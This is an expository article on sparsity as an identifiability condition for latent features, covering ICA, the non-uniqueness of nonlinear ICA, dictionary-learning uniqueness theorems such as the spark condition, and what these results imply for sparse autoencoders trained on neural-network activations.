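# Sparsity as an identifiability condition for latent features

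## What it means for hidden factors to be identifiable

A statistical model is identifiable when the distribution of the data determines the model's unknown quantities, so that no two settings of them produce the same distribution. Identifiability matters most for latent-variable models, which explain observations by hidden factors, such as the separate voices behind a set of microphone recordings or the biological processes behind the activity of thousands of genes. Many of these models are not identifiable because different sets of hidden factors explain the data equally well. An analyst who fits such a model gets one of those sets without knowing whether it is the correct one.

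Sparsity is one of the assumptions that can remove the ambiguity. A list or table of numbers is sparse when most of its entries are zero. In several settings, mathematicians have proved that data have only one sufficiently sparse explanation, apart from trivial changes such as reordering. This matters for neural networks because researchers train sparse models on a network's internal activity and interpret the directions they recover as the network's own features. In doing so, they assume that the data have only one sparse explanation.

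### Models that no data can separate

The general model is x = g(z), where z = (z₁, …, zₙ) is the vector of latent factors, x is the observation, and g is the mixing function, the unknown map from factors to observations. The analyst has only samples of x, so a candidate explanation consists of a mixing function and a distribution for the factors. Two candidates are observationally equivalent when they yield the same distribution of x. More data cannot distinguish between them, because it only improves the estimate of that shared distribution.

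*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives an example. A computer draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports "heads" if the number is positive. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ, so it is 84% whether μ and σ are both 1 or both 5. A million tosses would let us estimate the ratio precisely, but not μ or σ individually.

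The same thing happens in large generative models. Moran and Aragam (2026) point out in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* that two such models can assign identical probabilities to all data while their internal mechanisms differ completely. The usual measures of quality compare distributions over x, so both models get the same score. Good reconstruction or realistic samples are therefore weak evidence that a model has found the right factors.

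*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition of identifiability that makes the remaining ambiguity explicit. A class of models is identifiable up to a set of tolerable changes to the factors if, whenever two models in the class yield the same distribution of x, one of those changes turns one model into the other. The guarantee covers the true process only if that process belongs to the class. A claim of identifiability is also incomplete unless it specifies the set of tolerable changes, which is the theorem's indeterminacy.

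Four indeterminacies recur in the literature. In the table below, the true factors are an object's horizontal position, vertical position and brightness in an image.

| Indeterminacy | Relation of recovered factors ẑ to true factors z | What one recovered coordinate might be |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering with rescaling | each ẑᵢ is a nonzero constant times one true factor | −2 × brightness |
| Reordering with a separate invertible function of each factor | each ẑᵢ is an invertible function of one true factor | brightness cubed |
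| Linear | ẑ = Mz for some invertible matrix M | 0.6 × horizontal position + 0.8 × brightness |
| Block-wise | each group of recovered factors is an invertible function of one group of true factors | the object's distance from a corner of the image, with no trace of brightness |

Most theorems also allow a constant shift, which matters little. It matters more whether a single recovered coordinate has a meaning. Under either kind of reordering it does, because each coordinate depends on one true factor. If that dependence is a continuous invertible function, it also preserves or reverses the ranking of values. Some nonlinear results are weaker. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that in the simplest models of one family, analysts can recover only the squares of the factors, so they cannot distinguish +2 from −2. Under linear identifiability, the recovered space contains the brightness direction,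 but finding it requires labelled examples or a further assumption. Block-wise identifiability separates position from brightness but leaves the two position coordinates mixed together.

### Linear ICA and the trouble with Gaussians

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the best-understood case. It assumes that the factors are statistically independent and, in its basic form, that the mixing is linear, meaning x = Az for an invertible matrix A. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives a full modern proof of the classical theorem that A and z are unique up to reordering, rescaling and shifts if the factors are independent, none is constant and at most one is Gaussian. Once the analyst sets every factor's mean to 0 and variance to 1, only order and sign remain undetermined.

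One way to understand the restriction on Gaussians is through the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables tends to be closer to Gaussian than its parts, so the analyst can look for the least Gaussian directions in the data. Excess kurtosis, a measure built from fourth powers that equals zero for a Gaussian, makes this exact. For independent factors of unit variance and weights w of unit length, the excess kurtosis of the mixture is the sum of wⱼ⁴ times the excess kurtosis of factor j. A uniform factor has an excess kurtosis of −1.2. Mixing two of them equally, with weights of 0.71 each, shrinks the value to (0.25 + 0.25) × (−1.2) = −0.6. Only the unmixed factors reach the full magnitude of 1.2, so a search for the largest magnitude finds them. If the factors are Gaussian, excess kurtosis is zero in every direction, and the search cannot tell factors from mixtures. Forré also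 shows that the theorem does not depend on kurtosis and needs only non-Gaussianity of any form.

No measure of independence can single out the original factors if they are Gaussian. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian factors is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the factors by any angle leaves it unchanged. The rotated factors are also independent standard Gaussians, and multiplying A on the right by the inverse rotation gives the same x. Every angle therefore gives an equally good solution. Uniform factors, by contrast, fill a square, which a 45-degree rotation turns into a diamond. Inside the diamond, when one coordinate is large, the other must be close to zero. The rotated coordinates are therefore dependent, and requiring independence rules out that rotation.

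Hyvärinen and colleagues give a short proof of this contrast. If two sets of independent, unit-variance factors both explain the data, they must differ by an orthogonal matrix U, which is a rotation with possible reflections. Because the factors in each set are independent, the log-density is a sum of one-variable terms, so its matrix of second derivatives is diagonal in both coordinate systems. This gives U D Uᵀ = C, where D and C are the two diagonal matrices. For non-Gaussian factors, the entries of D vary from point to point, and one can choose a point where they all differ. A matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only one set of eigenvectors up to order and sign, so U can only reorder the factors and flip their signs. For standard Gaussians, D is minus the identity matrix everywhere, so any orthogonal U satisfies the equation.

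### Nonlinear mixing destroys uniqueness

For most interesting data, g has to be nonlinear. Pixels, for example, do not depend linearly on an object's position. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed that if g can be any smooth invertible function, infinitely many solutions always exist, and explained how to construct families of them. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen describes the solution in the full version (*Neural Networks*, 1999) as "highly non-unique" if the data have no temporal structure.

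One construction goes back to Darmois in the early 1950s. It takes the first observed variable, x₁, as the first estimated factor. The second is the rank of x₂ among all data points that share the same x₁, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. This fraction is uniformly distributed whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. The construction doesn't use the true factors, and it could start from any other smooth combination of x₁ and x₂, so almost anything computed from the data can be an independent component. Gresele and colleagues add that it returns independent components even when the true factors were dependent.

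In *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022) credit Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) with a different construction that reuses the Gaussian rotation. For example, two independent factors might each be uniform between 0 and 1, and equal (0.84, 0.50) at one data point.

1. Replace each factor by the standard Gaussian value that has the same rank. About 84% of a standard Gaussian lies below 1 and half of it lies below 0, so the point becomes (1, 0).
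2. Rotate by 45 degrees. The point moves to (0.71, 0.71).
3. Convert each coordinate back to its rank. About 76% of a standard Gaussian lies below 0.71, so the point returns as (0.76, 0.76).

Step 1 yields independent Gaussians because it transforms each factor separately. Step 2 keeps them independent because of the same rotational symmetry that prevents linear ICA from recovering Gaussian factors. Step 3 again transforms each coordinate separately, so the new factors are independent and uniform, like the old ones. Three data points illustrate how the new factors differ from the old ones.

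| True factors | Gaussian values | After rotation | New factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.84, 0.50) | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.76, 0.76) |
| (0.16, 0.50) | (−1, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0.24, 0.24) |
| (0.50, 0.84) | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) | (0.24, 0.76) |

Only the first true factor changes between the top two rows, yet both new factors change. The alternative model's mixing function undoes the three steps and then applies g, so it reproduces every observation exactly. The angle was arbitrary. Every angle except multiples of 90 degrees, which only reorder and flip the factors, gives another wrong model that fits perfectly. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps, because a nonlinear model can turn any continuous factor into a Gaussian one and back.

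*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) brought this argument to machine learning. Informally, a representation is disentangled when a change in one true factor changes one coordinate of the representation. The paper's theorem states that for any two or more independent factors z that have a density, there are infinitely many invertible maps f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. The proof follows the three steps above, using a rotation matrix with no zero entries. Suppose an unsupervised method recovers z perfectly. A second model with factors f(z) yields the same data, and if that model were the true one, the same output would be completely entangled. Because the method only has access to x, it must fail for at least one of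 the two models. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data does not change this.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets with 50 random seeds per setting. Random seeds and tuning choices seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without the true labels. These results fit the theorem, but all six methods were variants of the variational autoencoder with penalties that mostly encouraged uncorrelated or independent coordinates, so the experiments provide little evidence about sparsity.

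The theorem concerns arbitrary generative processes, but real ones may have structure that a method can exploit. Moran and Aragam name two ways to do so, which are to restrict the form of the model or to collect richer data from several environments. Sparsity mostly works by restricting the model. The main alternative uses richer data that includes an observed auxiliary variable, such as a time index or class label. This variable shifts the distributions of the factors and so increases the number of constraints that independence imposes.

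### The truth, the same answer twice, and what training finds

So far identifiability has meant agreement with the true factors, but much of the evidence about neural networks comes from training a model twice and comparing the results. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates the two ideas. A method has structural identifiability if every optimal solution matches the true factors, up to the stated indeterminacy and perhaps a small error. It has statistical identifiability if all optimal solutions match each other, up to the same indeterminacy and error. This second definition doesn't refer to true factors.

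Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, because solutions that all match the truth also match one another. The converse is false. Suppose two independent factors of equal variance enter the data along directions 60 degrees apart. Principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance, returns the same two directions every time, but they cannot both match the true directions, which are not perpendicular.

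Agreement between runs also depends on the indeterminacy one allows. Nelson and colleagues compared two separately trained copies of Pythia-160M, a small language model. The average mismatch was 0.219 of the diameter of the representation space after the best reordering of coordinates, and 0.131 after the best linear map. The claim that two models "learned the same representation" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the kind of comparison. The term "statistical identifiability" also needs care, because Moran and Aragam use it for recovery of the factors themselves, as opposed to the causal graph that connects them.

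Even if a model is identifiable, a given training procedure may not find the solution. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model, not the estimation method. The definitions of Nelson and colleagues concern exact minimisers of the expected loss, so they assume infinite data and perfect optimisation. Forré treats identifiability and learnability separately even for linear ICA, first proving uniqueness and then working out when the correct solution is a stable resting point of a standard algorithm. These two conditions coincide when the analyst has specified the factors' distributions correctly. They may not coincide for larger models, so training can miss a unique solution.

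### Dictionaries, sparse autoencoders and superposition

Dictionary learning describes each data point as x ≈ Dc. The columns of the matrix D, called atoms, are directions in the data space. The sparse code c lists how much of each atom the point contains, and almost all its entries are zero. Hyvärinen and colleagues observe that this is very close to ICA. Unlike ICA, dictionary learning allows for noise and has more atoms than x has dimensions. The ICA theorem above assumes an invertible matrix, so it does not apply directly.

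A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that learns such a dictionary from another network's activations, the numbers that one layer produces for a given input. Its encoder multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix, adds a constant and, in the simplest version, sets negative results to zero; the output is the code c. Its decoder multiplies c by the dictionary D and adds another constant to rebuild x. Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt vector while keeping c sparse, either by penalizing large coefficients or by capping how many can be nonzero. The "observations" here are activations rather than text or images, and the hypothesis is that the other network builds each activation vector by adding up a few feature directions.

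Researchers want more atoms than dimensions because a layer can store more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. This is called superposition. For example, a plane can hold three features as unit vectors 120 degrees apart. When one is active at strength 1, a measurement along either of the others gives −0.5. This interference is tolerable if features are rarely active together.

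The same picture shows why identifiability depends so heavily on sparsity. The three vectors add up to zero, so the codes (1, 0, 0) and (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) rebuild the same point, as does any code made by adding one constant to all three entries. Without a preference for sparse codes, there is no reason to choose (1, 0, 0) over the others. The dictionary is also unknown, and any three directions that span the plane would rebuild every point equally well.

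### Where sparsity can enter

A sparse code is only one of three places for the assumption:

- **The code.** Few factors are active in any one data point. Dictionary learning and SAEs rely on this.
- **The map from factors to observations.** Each factor affects few of the observed variables. Zheng and colleagues express this through zeros in the table of partial derivatives of g, and their idea is that a wrong solution tends to need a denser table. If x₁ depends only on z₁ and x₂ only on z₂, two of the four entries are nonzero; after a 45-degree rotation of the factors, all four are.
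- **The way factors change or influence outcomes.** Few factors shift from one moment or environment to the next, or few matter for any one outcome. Zheng and colleagues trace part of their own proof technique to work of this type by Lachapelle and colleagues.

One kind of sparsity does not imply another. When people in a room mostly take turns talking, few voices are active at any moment, so the code is sparse, but every microphone picks up every voice, so the map is dense. When the sources are machines that hum steadily, each with a microphone beside it, the code is dense and the map is sparse. A theorem that assumes one kind of sparsity therefore does not support a method that relies on another.

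This gives an order to the questions involved in judging whether a sparse method has found the true features, since each answer depends on the earlier ones. For instance, agreement between two runs is hard to interpret without knowing whether the data allowed one solution or many.

1. Which theorem covers this kind of sparsity, and up to what indeterminacy?
2. Do the theorem's assumptions hold for these data, as far as anyone can check?
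3. Did training reach the solution that the theorem shows to be unique?
4. Do the recovered factors return on retraining, match known factors where those exist, and do better than random controls?
5. If the data are a network's activations, are the atoms the network's own features, or only a good description of the activations?

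## Sparse codes: when only one dictionary fits the data

Sparsity can enter in three places, and the theory is simplest when it enters in the code, because dictionary learning assumes a linear map from code to data. Each data point is y = Aa, where the n × m matrix A is the true dictionary and its columns A₁, …, Aₘ are the atoms. The code a is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of its m entries are nonzero. There may be more atoms than dimensions (m > n), as in superposition. The goal is to recover both A and the codes from the data points alone.

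### The spark condition

Even an analyst who knows A may be unable to recover the codes. With more atoms than dimensions, infinitely many codes rebuild each point, and several of them may be k-sparse. The spark condition rules this out. It holds if no two different k-sparse codes give the same data point:

if Aa = Aa′ and both codes are k-sparse, then a = a′.

Two k-sparse codes differ in at most 2k entries, so the condition is equivalent to every set of 2k atoms being linearly independent. This requires at least 2k dimensions.

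The three vectors used earlier to illustrate superposition, 120 degrees apart in a plane, satisfy the condition for k = 1 because no two of them lie on the same line. They fail it for k = 2 because the codes (1, 0, 0) and (0, −1, −1) produce the same point. Whether a dictionary gives unique codes can therefore depend on how sparse the codes are.

### One dictionary from enough data

If A is also unknown, its atoms can be recovered only up to reordering and rescaling. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the spark condition and enough data remove all other ambiguity. For any m and k, one fixed list of k·C(m, k)² sparse codes is enough for every dictionary A that satisfies the spark condition, where C(m, k) is the number of possible supports (ways to choose k of the m atoms). If another matrix B with m columns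 can also produce all of A's data points for those codes, using k-sparse codes of its own, then B's atoms are A's atoms, reordered and rescaled, and the codes match accordingly.

The theorem assumes nothing else about B. An earlier result had required B to satisfy the spark condition too, which is hard to ensure during training. Under the Hillar–Sommer theorem, any method that rebuilds the data exactly from k-sparse codes has found the true dictionary. The theorem does not show whether a practical algorithm can achieve this exact reconstruction.

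For k = 1, m data points are enough, one for each atom. If yᵢ = Aᵢ and B reconstructs these points from 1-sparse codes, then each point is a multiple of a single atom of B. So Aᵢ = cᵢB_π(i), where π(i) is the index of that atom.

1. No cᵢ is zero. Otherwise Aᵢ would be the zero vector, and the code with a 1 in position i would give the same point as the code with all zeros. The spark condition forbids this.
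2. No two atoms of A are multiples of the same atom of B. If π(i) = π(j), then Aᵢ = (cᵢ/cⱼ)Aⱼ, so a code that uses only atom i and a code that uses only atom j give the same point. The spark condition allows this only if i = j.
3. The m atoms of A therefore have m different partners in B, which uses up all of B's atoms. Each Aᵢ is a nonzero multiple of its partner.
4. The codes follow. Replacing each atom of B by the matching multiple of its partner turns a sparse code on B into an equally sparse code on A for the same point. By the spark condition, that can only be the original code.

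For larger k, a data point lies in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by the atoms in its support, rather than being a multiple of one atom. The proof therefore matches subspaces first and then atoms.

A counting argument matches the subspaces. The list contains k·C(m, k) codes for each support, chosen so that any k of them are linearly independent. B has only C(m, k) supports, so at least k of the resulting points from each original support share a support in B. Those k points span the subspace of their original support. They also lie in the span of k atoms of B, which has dimension at most k, so the two subspaces coincide.

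A combinatorial lemma then shows that matching subspaces imply matching atoms. If two supports of A share all but one of their atoms, the spark condition ensures that their subspaces intersect in exactly the span of the k − 1 shared atoms. The matching subspaces of B have the same intersection, and Hillar and Sommer show that it is also the span of k − 1 atoms of B. A match between groups of k atoms therefore implies a match between groups of k − 1, and repeating this step eventually matches single atoms.

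Their example has three atoms and k = 2. Suppose A₁ and A₂ span the same plane as B₂ and B₃, A₁ and A₃ span the same plane as B₁ and B₂, and A₂ and A₃ span the same plane as B₁ and B₃. A₁ and B₂ both lie in the first two planes, which meet along a single line, so A₁ is a multiple of B₂. By the same reasoning, A₂ is a multiple of B₃ and A₃ is a multiple of B₁.

### Six atoms in four dimensions

Suppose a dictionary has six atoms in four dimensions, with at most two active at a time. The spark condition requires any four atoms to be linearly independent, which takes at least four dimensions. There are C(6, 2) = 15 pairs of atoms that can be active together, and each pair spans a plane through the origin, so the data lie on 15 planes. Each atom lies in five of these planes, which intersect in the line it spans.

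The theorem's fixed list has 2 × 15² = 450 codes, or 30 for each support. Hillar and Sommer also prove that for any given dictionary, k + 1 random draws from each support are enough, with probability one. Here that means three draws per support, or 45 data points in total.

Random draws help because, with probability one, three points lie on a common plane through the origin only if they come from the same support. A rival dictionary must fit all 45 points onto its own 15 planes. Each support supplied only three points, so no plane can hold more than three, and each of the 15 must hold exactly three from one support. The two dictionaries therefore have the same planes, and uniqueness follows from the lemma. If the supports are also drawn at random, rather than used three times each, Hillar and Sommer's bound for 95% certainty is 900 points.

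### What the theorems need at realistic size

A fairly small SAE might have 4,096 atoms, with 40 active for each input. There are then C(4096, 40), or about 3 × 10⁹⁶, possible supports. Ten billion data points could cover at most one in 10⁸⁶ of them, so a theorem that requires every support to appear in the data cannot apply.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) showed that the data need not contain every support. It is enough that each atom occurs in the same number of supports and is the only atom common to all the supports that contain it. If the atoms are placed in a ring, the m runs of k consecutive atoms meet both requirements. For the six atoms, these runs are {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5}, {5, 6} and {6, 1}, and atom 2 is the only one in both {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Some arrangements need fewer supports. If k were 64,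 the 4,096 atoms would fit in a 64 × 64 grid, and its 128 rows and columns would be enough.

The number of data points stays enormous, however.

| Guarantee | Data points | 6 atoms, k = 2 | 4,096 atoms, k = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws from every support | (k + 1)·C(m, k) | 45 | about 10⁹⁸ |
| Fixed codes on a ring of m supports | m(k − 1)·C(m, k) + m | 96 | about 5 × 10¹⁰¹ |
| Fixed codes on every support | k·C(m, k)² | 450 | about 4 × 10¹⁹⁴ |

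C(m, k) remains in the second row because of the counting argument. The true codes may use only 4,096 supports, but a rival dictionary could scatter the points from any one of them across all 3 × 10⁹⁶ of its possible supports. Guaranteeing that 40 points share a rival support takes more than 39 × C(4096, 40) points. Garfinkle and Hillar note that a polynomial amount of data suffices if k stays fixed as m grows, or if the rival codes use relatively few supports. The first condition helps little here because the polynomial has degree 40 when k = 40. The second restricts the solutions the analyst considers and would need its own justification.

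These bounds are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. In Garfinkle and Hillar's simulations of small cases, the counting step almost always succeeded with a small fraction of the data the theorem requires. So for an SAE of ordinary size, the theorems don't guarantee that the dictionary is unique, but they also give no reason to think it isn't.

Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment on photographs which suggests that sparse codes can be recovered from ordinary data. Researchers passed 16 × 16 image patches through a random matrix that halved the number of dimensions, then learned a dictionary from the compressed patches. Its atoms looked like noise, but correlating the learned codes with the original patches brought back the small striped patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. The codes were right despite the noisy atoms, so an atom's appearance is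 a poor test of whether it is correct.

Garfinkle and Hillar also relax two other assumptions, one of which is the spark condition. Suppose there are five perpendicular atoms and a sixth equal to A₁ + A₃ + A₅. Then A₆ − A₁ = A₃ + A₅, so two different 2-sparse codes give the same point and the condition fails. But if the data combine only neighbours in the ring, atoms 3 and 5 never occur together, and all six atoms are still recoverable.

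The other is the size of the dictionary. A dictionary with too few atoms cannot fit the data, but one with too many can, and the theorem then guarantees that it contains some of the true atoms but not all. If each atom belongs to r supports, each surplus atom lowers the guaranteed number by r − 1. In the ring with k = 40, r is also 40, so the theorem guarantees only that a learned dictionary with 105 surplus atoms contains at least one of the 4,096 true ones. In the grid, where r is 2, each surplus atom lowers the number by one. This matters for SAEs because their users choose the number of atoms without knowing the correct number.

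### Noise and restricted isometry

Under the spark condition, different codes give different points, but the points may be very close together. Two unit atoms one degree apart satisfy the condition for k = 1, yet the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give points only 0.017 apart, a difference that noise of the same size hides.

The restricted isometry property is the noise-tolerant counterpart. It requires a constant δ below 1 such that

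(1 − δ)‖a‖ ≤ ‖Aa‖ ≤ (1 + δ)‖a‖

for every a with at most 2k nonzero entries, where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. (Many texts square the lengths.) Suppose two k-sparse codes both rebuild a data point to within η. Their difference is 2k-sparse and A maps it to a vector no longer than 2η, so the codes differ by at most 2η/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.5 and η = 0.01, that is 0.04. The spark condition is a weak form of the left-hand inequality, in which the factor 1 − δ may be any positive number, however small.

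This calculation assumes a known dictionary. Garfinkle and Hillar use a similar lower bound on ‖Aa‖ when the dictionary is unknown. If a dictionary of the right size reconstructs every data point to within a small enough ε, then each true atom lies within C₁ε of a rescaled learned atom, so the error in the atoms grows only in proportion to the reconstruction error. For k = 1, C₁ is 1 divided by the smallest coefficient in the data. With coefficients of at least 0.5 and a reconstruction error of at most 0.01, each atom is off by at most 0.02. For larger k, C₁ also depends on the angles between the subspaces and can be very large if some of them nearly coincide.

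Almost every matrix with at least 2k rows satisfies the spark condition, but deciding whether a particular one does is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast in all cases. A quick test uses μ, the largest absolute inner product between two unit atoms. The condition holds if μ is below 1/(2k − 1). For k = 40, this requires every pair of atoms to be within about 0.7 degrees of perpendicular, which is impossible for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. A dictionary of that size can still satisfy the spark condition, so the test is inconclusive.

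How a method enforces sparsity also matters. Garfinkle and Hillar's main theorem covers methods that cap the number of nonzero coefficients at k, as some SAEs do. A second theorem, which needs still more data, covers methods that minimize the total number of nonzero coefficients. An SAE that penalizes the size of the coefficients doesn't exactly do either of these.

### Atoms that always occur together

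More data cannot help if the right combinations never occur. Suppose atoms A₁ and A₂ are always active together, with coefficients that vary freely. Define B₁ = A₁ + A₂ and B₂ = A₁ − A₂. The point 3A₁ + A₂ equals 2B₁ + B₂, and in general

a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ = ½(a₁ + a₂)B₁ + ½(a₁ − a₂)B₂.

Both dictionaries use two atoms for almost every point, so sparsity gives no reason to prefer the true one. Sparsity begins to favor the true dictionary once A₁ sometimes occurs alone. The point 3A₁ needs one atom from the true dictionary but two from the rival, since it equals 1.5B₁ + 1.5B₂.

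If the two coefficients are always equal, the sparsest code uses the wrong dictionary, because the single atom A₁ + A₂ reconstructs every point with one coefficient where the true code uses two. Requiring nonnegative coefficients, as many SAEs do, is not enough to identify the true dictionary either. The atoms A₁ − 0.2A₂ and A₂ − 0.2A₁ also reconstruct every nonnegative combination of A₁ and A₂ with nonnegative coefficients.

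It is also not enough for just one of the atoms to occur alone. Let A₁ sometimes occur by itself, but A₂ only together with A₁, as a feature for "dog" might occur only together with one for "animal". The data then determine the direction of A₁. But A₂ + cA₁ can replace A₂ for any number c, because

a₁A₁ + a₂A₂ = (a₁ − ca₂)A₁ + a₂(A₂ + cA₁),

and the new code is typically as sparse as the old one. To pin down both atoms, the data must include points with A₁ but not A₂ and points with A₂ but not A₁.

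Garfinkle and Hillar require each atom to be the only one common to all the supports that contain it, which is this condition applied to every pair of atoms. *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses another form of the condition, taken from Lachapelle and colleagues. For every factor, the observations that lack it must together contain all the other factors. Whether a network's features meet the condition has to be tested on its activations.

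### Two stages for nonlinear maps

Xu and colleagues study factors that are often absent from an observation. In their example, a fixed camera photographs a car park every day. The factors are the positions of particular cars, and different cars are present on different days. An absent factor is zero, so the code is sparse. The factors may depend on one another, which ICA does not allow.

Their first theorem concerns linear mixing. Suppose a linear encoder loses no information, and its outputs have on average no more nonzero entries than the true factors do. Under the condition on absent factors, the outputs are then the true factors, reordered and rescaled. A single linear map can undo the mixing only if there are no more factors than observed dimensions, so the theorem does not cover superposition. But it needs few supports, and observations with one factor present at a time would be enough.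 Like most identifiability theorems, it assumes that the exact distribution of the data is known, which would take unlimited samples.

The proof compares how often coordinates are active. Each recovered coordinate is a weighted sum of true factors, so it is nonzero whenever a factor with nonzero weight is present, apart from coincidences of probability zero. Each true factor can be paired with a recovered coordinate that gives it nonzero weight, so each recovered coordinate is active at least as often as its partner. The limit on nonzero entries rules out any extra activity. If a coordinate also gave weight to a second factor, it would have extra activity, because some observations contain that second factor but not the coordinate's partner. Each coordinate therefore depends on only one factor.

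For example, if two independent factors are each present half the time, the four patterns of presence are equally likely and contain 0, 1, 1 and 2 active factors, an average of 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates are active whenever either factor is present, so the counts become 0, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 1.5.

Sparsity alone is not enough when the mixing is nonlinear, as Xu and colleagues show with a counterexample. It has two Gaussian factors, present in the same four patterns, and a mixing function that simplifies to

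x₁ = 2 sinh(z₁/√2) cosh(z₂/√2), x₂ = 2 sinh(z₂/√2) cosh(z₁/√2).

Since sinh is zero only at zero and cosh is never zero, x₁ is zero exactly when z₁ is, and x₂ exactly when z₂ is. An analyst who took x₁ and x₂ to be the factors would fit the data perfectly, with exactly the right sparsity. But if z₁ stays at 1 while z₂ rises from 0 to 1, x₁ rises from 1.54 to 1.94, so x₁ still mixes the two factors.

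A general theorem in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) explains both results. Every rival explanation corresponds to a transition from the true factors to the factors it proposes. Assumptions about the mixing function allow one set of transitions, and assumptions about the distribution of the factors allow another. The factors remain ambiguous only up to transitions in both sets. Linear mixing allows all invertible linear transitions. Sparsity allows reordering and rescaling, but also some nonlinear transitions, including the one in the counterexample. Only reordering and rescaling, including sign changes, are in both sets.

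This suggests a two-stage proof in which one assumption reduces the ambiguity to a linear map and sparsity then removes the rest. Dictionary learning and SAEs assume that the data are sums of fixed directions, so they don't need to prove the first stage, but it does have to be proved when the mixing is nonlinear.

*Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (Kivva et al., 2022) proves that a mixture of Gaussians observed through a piecewise affine function is identifiable up to a single affine map. A piecewise affine function is made up of pieces, each a linear map plus a constant shift, and many neural networks compute functions of this kind. For example, a map that doubles the positive values of a standard Gaussian factor and leaves the negative ones unchanged produces a lopsided distribution, so requiring the recovered factor to be Gaussian rules that map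 out. The affine maps that remain include the rotations that make Gaussian factors unrecoverable in linear ICA. Sparsity can rule these out because rotating a sparse code makes it denser.

An absent factor is fixed at zero, so the joint Gaussian has no spread in that direction and is called degenerate. A degenerate Gaussian has no density, so Kivva and colleagues' proof, which requires one, does not apply. Xu and colleagues extended the argument to this case in 2024, but their theorem requires the analyst to know which observations have the same factors missing.

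Xu, Lachapelle and Magliacane (2026), in *Identifiability of Potentially Degenerate Gaussian Mixture Models With Piecewise Affine Mixing*, removed that requirement. They treat each pattern of active factors as one component of a Gaussian mixture and prove three results in turn:

1. If the recovered factors also follow a Gaussian mixture and the reconstruction is perfect, the recovered and true factors are related by an affine map within each component. This excludes a negligible set of symmetric cases.
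2. If the components also share a common point and a common set of axes, one affine map holds for all of them. Data in which inactive factors sit at fixed values have this property.
3. If the common axes are those of the factors themselves, inactive factors sit at zero, and no factor depends on another for its presence, then sparsity leaves only reordering and rescaling.

Their training method has two matching stages. It first fits an autoencoder that favours Gaussian codes, then freezes it and trains a second, affine autoencoder under a sparsity limit. The table gives results on simulated data. R² measures how well a linear map relates the recovered factors to the true ones. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average correlation between each true factor and its matched coordinate. Half the factors vary in each component unless marked otherwise in the table.

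| Simulated data | R², stage 1 | MCC, stage 1 | MCC, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 factors | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| 40 factors | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| 10 factors, axes rotated by 45 degrees | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 10 factors, inactive values 3 standard deviations from the mean | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| 10 factors, one varying per component | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

In the first two rows, the first stage recovers the right space but mixes the factors, and sparsity then separates them. The next two rows violate only the third result's assumptions. The first stage works as well as before, but sparsity no longer separates the factors. Recovery is poor in the last row, even though the data are sparsest there. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the first stage, because making the code Gaussian is harder when few factors vary. Greater sparsity can therefore weaken the first stage, even though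 the second stage depends on sparsity.

The same paper has an experiment on factors that always occur together. Its images show moving balls, each of which occasionally stays at a fixed position. A ball's horizontal and vertical coordinates become inactive at the same moments, so the theory predicts that the method can separate the balls but not the two coordinates of one ball. The test with four balls showed this block-wise recovery. Each ball's position was predictable from two of the eight recovered coordinates, with R² between 0.79 and 0.99, and the other six had an R² of zero.

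### Sparse codes inside a prediction task

A sparse code can also be an intermediate step between an input and a label. In *Sparling*, Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama (2026) consider tasks whose output depends on a few small patterns, or motifs, at particular places in the input. In one test, the input is a 100 × 100 image of three to six digits arranged in a rough circle, and the label is the sequence of digits. The model never receives the digits' positions. A full map of which digit is where has 100,000 entries, of which an average of 4.5 are nonzero.

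Their theorem applies to models whose motif detector looks only at a small window and is active exactly as rarely as the true one. If such a model predicts the labels with error below ε, its error in locating the motifs is below a constant times ε, apart from relabelling the motifs. The theorem mainly assumes that motifs are well separated, that a motif's exact appearance is independent of the overall layout, and that, for every kind of motif, changing a single one changes the label often enough.

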